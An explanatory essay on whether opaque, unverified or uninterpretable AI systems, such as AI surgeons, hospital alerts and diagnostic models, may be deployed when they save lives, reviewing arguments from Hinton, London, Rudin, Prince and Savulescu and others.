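# Whether Unverified or Uninterpretable AI Systems May Be Deployed When They Save Lives

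## What "unverified" and "uninterpretable" mean, and the choice they pose

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Even the designers of a large network cannot say how it gets from a given input to a given output, and they can rarely prove how it will behave in untested situations. Some of these systems still appear to save lives. Doctors, regulators, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people may use them before anyone can explain or guarantee what they do.

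On 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked Twitter users to imagine having cancer and choosing between a "black box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works" but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked (quoted in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*). In a December 2018 interview at a G7 conference, reprinted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he had said that it would be "a complete disaster" for regulators to insist on explanations, and that they should judge AI systems by how they perform. AI surgeons have since become less hypothetical; *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention.

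### Ten more cures per hundred

Out of a hundred patients, the human surgeon cures 80 and the AI surgeon cures 90. Medical researchers often convert such a difference into a number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive an intervention for one more person to benefit. It equals one divided by the difference in rates. Here that is 1 / (0.90 − 0.80) = 10, so one more patient is cured for every ten who go to the AI surgeon instead of the human. The number is much higher when the outcome is rare. If a warning system cut deaths on a ward from 4% of patients to 3%, there would be a quarter fewer deaths, but the number needed to treat would be 100.

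Nobody can tell which of the ten patients was cured because the AI operated. When the benefit is a prevented death, it is usually called a statistical life, meaning that someone in the population is alive who would otherwise have died, but no record shows who. The patients who die in surgery performed by the AI can be identified, and their families will want to know what happened.

The ten extra cures are also a net figure. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* asks how far the AI's ten failures overlap with the human's twenty. If the human would also have failed all ten, the AI surgeon cures ten more people and fails nobody whom the human would have cured. If there is no overlap, it cures all twenty patients whom the human would have failed and fails ten whom the human would have cured. The success rates are 90% for the AI and 80% for the human in both cases. But without overlap,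 a hospital that could tell the two groups apart could cure everyone by sending each patient to the right surgeon.

The public tends to side with Hinton when forced to choose between interpretability and accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In one, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", across twenty uses from parole review to sorting photographs, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. Participants cared most about interpretability when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when more interpretability meant less accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, even under those conditions.

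### What the example takes for granted

Hinton's patient knows both cure rates, which a real patient rarely would. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, called the choice a misleading dichotomy in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021), partly because no rational person would decide on an average without knowing how it was calculated. His imagined patient asks the manufacturer about the training data and learns that they are private. Comparisons can also mislead when the two surgeons see different patients, since a team that picks easy cases will have a higher cure rate. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), most clinicians had no particular wish to understand the algorithm as long as high accuracy "was guaranteed".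 Their view depends mostly on that guarantee, which Hinton's example assumes.

The example also assumes that the cure rates apply to the person choosing. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, replied to Hinton by asking about the 10%: what if the developers had trained the AI surgeon mostly on white men, and it did worse for Black people and women? An average can hide this. Suppose 80% of patients are in a group where the AI cures 95%, and the other 20% are in a group where it cures 70%. The overall rate is still 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group are better off with the human. Individuals can also differ in ways that no group label captures. *Need for individual causal effects* gives a made-up table of eight patients in which a new operation shortens life by two years on average, but three of the patients live longer with it. The human rate is also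 an average, taken over many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90%.

Finally, a botched operation harms the patient, who at least in principle agreed to it. But many uses of AI carry third-party risk, meaning risk to people who neither use the system nor benefit from it, such as a pedestrian who did not choose the software driving an oncoming car.

Choosing a surgeon is also a separate question from deciding what the law should allow, since a patient may prefer the human and still not want the AI banned. Baeza-Yates would take a human surgeon with AI support, an option that Hinton leaves out, but thinks the AI surgeon should probably be legal, under strict rules on training data, tests for bias, and warnings, like those on medicines, about the patients it does not suit. Cancer patients seem to want the combination as well. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* describes a survey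 in which 84% of respondents said that an assurance of continued professional involvement would make AI more acceptable to them. Baeza-Yates also notes that AI surgeons learn from expert human ones, who become expert by operating on routine cases, so some patients would have to accept the worse surgeon for future machines to improve.

### Opacity, interpretability and explanation

An opaque system, or black box, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see, but experts cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Some writers also apply the term to formulas that a company keeps secret, as Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and leading critic of black boxes, does in Duke Engineering's *Opening the Black Box*. Publishing a secret formula solves that problem, but publishing every number inside a neural network does little to explain how it works. The reason, Hinton said in his 2018 interview,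 is that a trained network stores what it has learned as something like a billion numbers. He added that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) borrows a distinction from the researcher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the network's final settings, which can change with tiny differences in the data or in the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the finished network gives a particular output for a particular input, such as why it classified a patient's scan as malignant. By contrast, a neurosurgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm can cite the patient's age, the aneurysm's shape and position, and the estimated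 risk of rupture, as *Beyond the Black Box* points out, and the family can challenge that reasoning.

Hinton thinks people overestimate how well they can explain their own judgments. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he writes a 2 on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a 2. Whatever features people name, he can produce another handwritten 2 that lacks them. He thinks radiologists read scans in much the same way and arrive at their stated reasons afterwards.

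An interpretable model is one that its makers built so that people can follow how it reaches each output. A decision tree, for example, follows explicit rules: if the patient is over 70, check the blood pressure; if that is below a set value, call a doctor. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces afterwards. One common kind, the saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained. Explanations of one output are called local, and explanations of the whole model are called global.

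A post hoc explanation may not match what the model did. Rudin argues that it cannot match completely, since a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a study in which three neural networks sorted brain scans by stage of dementia, each with more than 82% accuracy. LIME's explanations highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have misdescribed them, and the pictures alone cannot show which. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such explanations only approximate the model, but argue that an approximation can still help a clinician notice when an output is wrong.

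### Validation, verification and alignment

Validation is evidence, weak or strong, from data or trials that a system performs well at its intended task. Hildt describes a neural network that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher, without giving reasons, when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. Researchers first ran it on recorded calls, where it caught more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. They then tested it in a randomized trial on live calls, where the alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised. Both studies count as validation, but only the trial measured what happened when dispatchers had to act on the output. Even a trial like this may not measure the outcomes that matter to the patient, such as death or readmission.

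Validation also holds only for conditions like those of the test. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* discusses the legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried's work on secret DNA-matching software. He would have courts look at the number and quality of the studies and compare the test conditions with those of the case at hand. The Copenhagen system used a Danish language model and had trouble with dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use.

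Verification means showing that a system meets a stated specification. The strongest form is mathematical proof, which covers only what the specification states. An engineer might prove that the software in a drug pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour, because that limit can be stated exactly. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers turned to neural networks to recognize them. Engineers can prove narrower things about a network, for instance that a slight change to one particular image will not alter its answer.

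Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. The concept matters a great deal for a system that makes plans and carries them out, but it barely applies to one that can only answer "cancer" or "no cancer". An alignment guarantee would be an assurance, stronger than good test results, that a system will stay aligned once it is in use. People who call an AI system "unverified" may mean that it lacks a proof or that it lacks this guarantee, and each would require a different remedy.

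A system can have one of these assurances without the others. The Copenhagen alert is opaque but has been tested in a randomized trial. A decision tree that a doctor has just sketched is interpretable, but until someone tests it, nobody knows whether it helps or harms patients. Reading it might reveal a foolish step, but it won't show how often a sensible-looking step goes wrong. A chatbot may answer thousands of medical questions well while its makers have no assurance about what it will do when given access to patient records and an instruction to cut costs.

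### Three cases

A hospital alert built on a neural network is the case most like Hinton's surgeon. The software reads data that the hospital already collects, such as an electrocardiogram, and warns a doctor that a patient may be in danger. The doctor can ignore the warning, but nobody can explain why it went off. The task is narrow, and the hospital can count deaths with and without the alert. Most of the risk falls on the patients the alert is meant to help, but other people bear some of it. Hildt notes that false alarms in Copenhagen could send ambulances to people who did not need them instead of to people who did.

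A driverless car makes decisions without a human driver. SAE International grades vehicles from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation), and the system does the driving from level 3 upwards. Regulators can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. But the victims of a failure may be cyclists or children on a crossing, who had no chance to decline the risk.

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single task and so no single cure rate. One person might ask it whether a chest pain can wait until morning, while a laboratory might use it to develop a new drug, perhaps letting it write and run its own programs. Its use in research could save far more lives than any ward alert, but those benefits lie in the future and are hard to estimate. The possible harm is even harder to bound, because a model with so many uses can fail in many ways, some of them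 far from medicine.

### Four positions

One view is that proven results are enough. The philosopher Alex John London, quoted in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Rudin holds that people must be able to understand the system, and in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) she urges designers to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Others stress the harm of delay. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would usually lead to more deaths than allowing cars only slightly safer than the average driver. The last view is that powerful general-purpose AI must be held back until people can control it, whatever good it might do in the meantime.

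This last camp draws partly on Hinton's warnings. He left Google in 2023 and has warned, as Fortune reports, that AI might one day become smarter than humans and act in ways they cannot control. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he says there is no chance of halting development and that the only hope is to work out how to make a superintelligent AI "benevolent". He can believe this and still want the AI surgeon to be legal, because the surgeon does one job and has a record at it, while no record yet exists for a machine more capable than the people who would have to stop it.

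## The view that proven results are enough

Hinton wants people to judge the AI surgeon by its results. Alex John London, the philosopher who pointed to doctors' long use of aspirin, made an influential argument for this view in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. It finds no consensus and describes London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

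London's first premise is that doctors often do not know why their treatments work. Besides aspirin, he cites lithium, which doctors have prescribed to stabilize mood for half a century without knowing for certain how it works. McCoy and colleagues, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, add the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass for obesity. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can calculate whether a bridge will bear a load before anyone builds it because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors lack this knowledge for most diseases.

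The second premise is that theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

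Third, London holds that rigorous testing is a better guide than theory. A randomized trial can show that a treatment changes an outcome even if everyone is mistaken about the reason. He concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, accuracy shown by testing can justify using a system that nobody can explain. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand leads to missed diagnoses and needless further tests. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for these harms.

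London's first premise, that doctors manage without explanations, is not enough to support this conclusion, because it might only show that doctors have a bad habit. He also needs the history of failed theories to argue that a good explanation is weaker evidence than a good trial, and his argument applies only when such a trial has been done.

### Is a model like a drug?

Thomas Grote, a philosopher whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, objects that a drug's trial results carry over to new hospitals much better than a model's do. Distribution shift can lower a model's performance even in another hospital in the same city. Grote cites software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The software outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor.

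Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which outsiders can assess if developers are open about how they built the system. They add that an explainable model can fail in a new hospital too. This seems right, since explaining each output would not have improved the lighting in Thailand. But the reply does not repair the analogy with drugs, because a hospital can usually rely on a drug trial that someone else ran, whereas a hospital that buys a model may have to test it again on its own patients and equipment. London points out that drug results do not transfer perfectly either, because patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. Grote's objection therefore means that proving a model works takes more testing, and that the proof holds for less time, but it does not show that explanation could replace that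 proof.

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues against the comparison with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows the main facts behind the decision: the patient's unstable moods, the share of such people who improved in trials, and the ages and backgrounds of the participants. If the patient is very unlike those participants, the doctor can decide against the drug. A doctor who receives a recommendation from an opaque system does not know which facts about the patient the recommendation was based on.

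Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the system's training data, just as they would with the participants in a drug trial. Chan anticipates a similar argument and responds that a doctor who knows the ages in the data still doesn't know whether age affected this particular recommendation. This is not a very strong objection to a system that does one thing, such as a ward alert. A trial can show how patients of different ages fared with and without the alert, which is about as much as the doctor knows about lithium.

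The objection is harder to meet when a system chooses among many treatments. Chan imagines it recommending a drug that researchers have tested only against some other illness, so the doctor has no relevant trial to consult. A defender of London could reply that researchers should then test the system itself, comparing patients whose doctors follow its recommendations with patients whose doctors don't. But participants in that trial would receive many different treatments, whereas everyone in the treatment group of a lithium trial takes lithium. Suppose 10,000 patients follow the system's advice and 20 of them get an unusual drug that harms them all. The overall success rate would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which the trial would probably not detect. The drug analogy is therefore much better for narrow systems than for open-ended ones.

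Chan does allow doctors to use opaque systems when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose, or when the doctor can confirm the answer independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker's suggestions. The second exception is safe but loses much of the benefit, because a system that detects patterns no doctor could find is most valuable where no doctor can confirm its answer.

Blackman and Veerapen give examples that do not involve drugs. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that doctors never explain biomedically. Doctors also diagnose some conditions by ruling out everything else, and they follow clinical guidelines even though about half of the recommendations lack direct evidence. These examples show that explanation is not a general condition of medical practice. The guidelines only partly support London's view, though, because by his standard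 any untested recommendation is a problem, including one made by a committee.

### Trust in a reliable process

A trial's results come from past patients, and a doctor needs some reason to think that the next patient will also benefit. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, find that reason in the reliability of the process. They defend computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and a colleague first developed for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. If dose-AI is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives for this patient is right, though none of them can retrace the calculation.

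Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can use robustness analysis to check whether a result depends on the model's core features or on an artificial simplification. They can also look at how well earlier systems and methods of this kind have worked, and ask experts to judge the system. Durán and Jongsma give expert judgement the most weight in medicine.

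Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could give doctors a reason to trust a program. Suppose a second program draws a heat map of the parts of a mole that led the first program to classify it as cancer. The doctor then needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Durán and Jongsma are not fully consistent about transparency. They say that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Their argument works better if they treat transparency as a fifth kind of evidence, useful where developers can get it.

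The theory also has Grote's problem, because a process is reliable only for some range of cases. A good record at one hospital gives doctors at another a reason to try a system, but not yet to believe its results. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

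Being justified in believing an algorithm's output does not settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. The choice depends on which risk is worse, and accuracy figures do not measure that. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors and patients to deliberate over the output before anyone acts on it.

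### Whether doctors meet the standard

London also observes that doctors are opaque themselves. They adjust treatments for a patient's age, sex and other illnesses in ways that go beyond the evidence, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust them differently. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue more generally, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that critics hold AI to a standard that people do not meet. Like Hinton, they think people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. A human credit checker, in an example they quote, may decide largely on a first impression and favour a well-dressed applicant, but nobody requires him to describe what happened in his brain.

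Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction among explanations of behaviour based on physics, on design, and on beliefs and desires. Everyday explanations are of the last kind. For example, Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think AI should offer something similar, such as which factors influenced a result most and what change would have reversed it. They support a legal right to explanation and object only to demands for the system's inner workings. They criticise, among others, a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee called it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant delaying its use. Zerilli and colleagues warn that such a rule would keep neural networks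 out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

Their diagnosis has some psychological support. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms than from people because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument as two premises in order to reject it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The second premise looks especially vulnerable. Even if doctors and machines are equally opaque, people might still want more transparency from machines because machines are capable of more.

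Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard that demands more transparency from algorithms than from people. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people after a faulty sensor reported the wrong angle and the stability software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have helped them. Engineers can inspect and change such a design, but nobody can redesign a pilot or a doctor. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people bear more responsibility for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and that this justifies the higher standard.

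Their second argument is that some networks do not have reasons of the everyday kind. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures using 1,200 inputs, each the colour of a pixel. A decisive feature might be x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is an input. No belief about dogs corresponds to that formula. A simpler explanation in terms of ears and tails might satisfy a user, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to the network. They argue that only an account of the design is available for such systems, so people should ask for that.

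*AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) grants that the human brain is also a black box, but points out that a patient can question a doctor about a decision.

These arguments are good reasons to require developers to document what a system depends on and to let investigators examine it after a failure. They are much weaker reasons to withhold a system that has done better than doctors in trials. The Boeing software followed rules that engineers had written, so a full account of its design could reveal the fault. The same account of a neural network might reveal which sensors and data it uses, but not why it fails on a particular patient. Günther and Kasirzadeh describe their double standard as a default and accept that other considerations might override it, such as the risk of blocking uses where powerful systems could bring a breakthrough.

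### Prince and Savulescu's conditions

Prince and Savulescu (2025), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, accept much of London's case but deny that accuracy is enough. They oppose blanket bans on opaque systems and work from particular cases instead of a single moral theory. They treat only accuracy and reliability as necessary in every case, meaning that the system must do at least as well as doctors in rigorous tests. It usually also needs at least one further reason in its favour, which varies with the decision.

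| Situation | Do they permit an accurate opaque system? | What else they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or prognosis | Usually | A doctor checks that the output fits medical knowledge and explains it to the patient |
| Choice of treatment | Yes, if the patient agrees | The patient knows that the system is opaque and decides together with the doctor |
| Serious and urgent emergencies | Generally yes | Doctors may act without consent or explanation, as they already do in emergencies |
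| Remote areas with little or no care | Yes, if it is accurate enough | Patients can ask for a doctor to review the decision |
| Allocation of organs and other decisions about fairness | Often not | Explanations, or people who audit each decision before it takes effect |
| Advice that conflicts with medical theory and has no other support | Generally not | A possible exception if the system is highly accurate and a terminally ill patient with no alternative consents |
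| A system that is accurate only for a privileged group | No | Testing and correction for bias |

Prince and Savulescu argue that accuracy is not sufficient, using the case of a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque system proposes a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients. Her doctor proposes another, which has a 50% chance of working but comes with an explanation. The number needed to treat is 1 / (0.70 − 0.50) = 5, a large advantage for the system. They would still leave the choice to her, because after ten years without answers she might value an explanation more than better odds, or she might just want the pain to stop.

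Organ allocation is different because it requires a moral judgment as well as a prediction. A system might accurately predict which patients would survive longest with a new liver, but whether survival should decide who gets one is a moral question, and a patient who is turned down can reasonably ask how it was answered. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises a similar worry about withdrawing treatment. Disputes over withdrawal often arise because doctors have not made clear whether they think the treatment would fail or think the hospital should use its resources for someone else. An opaque prediction could make this worse, although the paper accepts that greater accuracy may compensate.

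The weakest part of the account may be the doctor's check. In another of Prince and Savulescu's cases, a system predicts that a woman has a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and advises beta blockers. Her doctor points out that she has had neck and jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing, which makes the prediction plausible. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, defend a related idea, that understanding why a decision is correct matters more than seeing how the algorithm reached it. But the doctor's explanation may be unrelated to what the system detected, and surgeons once had a plausible but mistaken rationale for radical mastectomy. If London is right about the history of medicine, the doctor's check does more to reassure the patient than to protect her.

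Prince and Savulescu require a system to be as accurate as doctors, yet they would accept, within limits, one that gives rural patients less accurate care than city patients get. These claims are consistent only if the system is compared with the care those patients would otherwise receive, which may be none. That comparison is sensible, but it means the same system could be acceptable in one town and not in another.

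In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) go further in setting interpretability aside. They would assess each tool by the risk of deploying it, partly because interpretable large language models may be impossible.

### Systems without outcome evidence

London's argument does not cover a system that has merely scored well on old data. He wants developers to test a system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and to find the conditions under which it fails. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as conditions change. London thinks doctors can do without a theory of how a system works because a trial can take the theory's place,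 so few of the arguments against requiring explanations apply to a system that has not been tested this way.

A more accurate system may not improve patient outcomes, because people have to act on its output. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, note that people do not respond to an algorithm's output as they do to their own judgement or a colleague's advice. For example, the Copenhagen alert detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did but did not significantly improve the dispatchers' performance. Prince and Savulescu cite a Microsoft diagnostic system that was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, but those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or chatbots, so the figure is weak evidence of how patients would fare if a hospital added the system to ordinary care.

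Evidence that a system works for one task also doesn't justify using it for another. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated people with asthma as lower risk than others. The hospitals in the data had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. Critics of opaque systems often cite this case. London replies that the network was right about who would die given the usual care, which was all it could learn from its data. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who could do without that care, and nobody had validated it for that use. His rule would have prevented this if someone had noticed in time that the two tasks were different.

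## The view that people must be able to understand the system

In the pneumonia project, somebody noticed the problem in time because one of the models was easy to read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how this happened and why the team didn't use its most accurate model on patients. People who think a system must be understandable disagree about why. Rudin thinks understandable systems are usually just as accurate, so there is seldom a reason to use one that people can't understand. Others think understanding a system can be worth losing some accuracy, either because doctors make better use of a system they can follow or because they learn from its reasons.

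### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s the team wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. It compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77.

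The team had also trained a system that produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read it, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule turned up one night and the team took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real because such patients usually received intensive care.

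The researchers inferred that the neural networks made this mistake, since the networks had learned from the same kind of records, but nobody had seen them make it. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They worried more about similar patterns they had no way of finding. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment for pneumonia, and a network that had learned to rate them as low risk might send them home. The team decided to go ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

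Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a more flexible kind of model that people can still read. It gives each patient a score:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how many points one feature adds or subtracts, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). An average patient has a score of about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that patient's score to at least −1.2 and the risk to about 23% or more.

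In this model, too, asthma subtracted points. A doctor can see that on a graph and delete the term, or redraw the graph so that asthma adds points. The model also subtracted points for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason, and the original project had missed both. The readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these data.

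The case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal dangers that don't show up in test scores. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so rating asthmatics as low risk improved a model's score. A clinical trial might have exposed the danger, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone home instead of to intensive care. London's answer to this case depends on someone noticing that the task had changed, and people noticed in this case because they could read a rule.

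But the doctors recognized the rule as dangerous only because they already knew that asthma was a risk. Where medical theory is wrong, a doctor might delete a true pattern because it looks odd. The records also contain few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care, so whoever redraws the graph has to guess how many points asthma should add.

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

London assumes that choosing a readable model often means choosing a less accurate one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her claim is strongest for structured data, which consists of tables of features that are meaningful by themselves, such as age, blood pressure or number of previous admissions. She says complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data.

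One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar true and false positive rates. COMPAS's longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one.

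However, this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the formula secret, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. Her other cases are more relevant. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organizers asked for black boxes with explanations attached, but interpretable models performed just as well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more accuracy from being able to read the model, interpret its results and correct the data.

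Similar results exist in genetics. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) describes a model that groups genes by biological pathway and learns which pathways matter. The model predicted tumour volume at least as accurately as methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and used far fewer features.

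Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. She defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose accuracy is within some chosen margin of the best. Since data are finite, many quite different models may fit them almost equally well, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This is a conjecture, and even if a simple model exists, it may be very hard to compute. The conjecture is plausible for a table with 46 columns but less so for a photograph, where no single pixel means anything, so a short list of important pixels would explain nothing.

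For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures that the network has selected as typical. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in its training pictures. The network actually computes its answer from these comparisons, so they are not an explanation added later. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been approximately as accurate as the black boxes they came from. That is encouraging, but even a small loss of accuracy still matters in medicine, where one percentage point would mean 1,000 more wrong readings per 100,000 scans. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see which patch it matched but not why it counted the match as close.

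Models that people can understand are even harder to build for language. None of Rudin's main examples answers questions in words, and nobody has a list of meaningful features from which to build a chatbot substitute that people can understand. Bektaş and Gönen, who share her view, concede that simple scoring systems may lack accuracy on complex data.

Rudin's proposed rule is milder than her title suggests. She would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs equally well. Hinton's AI surgeon would be legal unless someone built an interpretable one that also cured 90% of patients. She also suggests a weaker rule, requiring anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. London has little reason to oppose this. It would take developers some effort, but it would test Rudin's claim one task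 at a time. She thinks many researchers currently don't try interpretable methods.

### When the less accurate system helps more

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that even if interpretable systems are less accurate, they may still be better for patients. They apply London's own phrase to his position, saying that a preference for accuracy can itself be a lethal prejudice. Their main reason is that doctors may ignore the more accurate system. Research on "algorithmic aversion" has found that people often reject a good algorithm's advice even after watching it succeed. They do so more often when they are experts, have seen it make a small mistake, or find it opaque.

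In a hypothetical example, doctors alone diagnose 75% of patients correctly, an opaque system 90%, and an interpretable one 85%. If doctors follow the opaque system half the time and otherwise rely on their own judgment, they will be right in 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 75 = 82.5% of cases. If they follow the interpretable system nine times out of ten, they will be right in 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 75 = 84%. This assumes that doctors are no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice.

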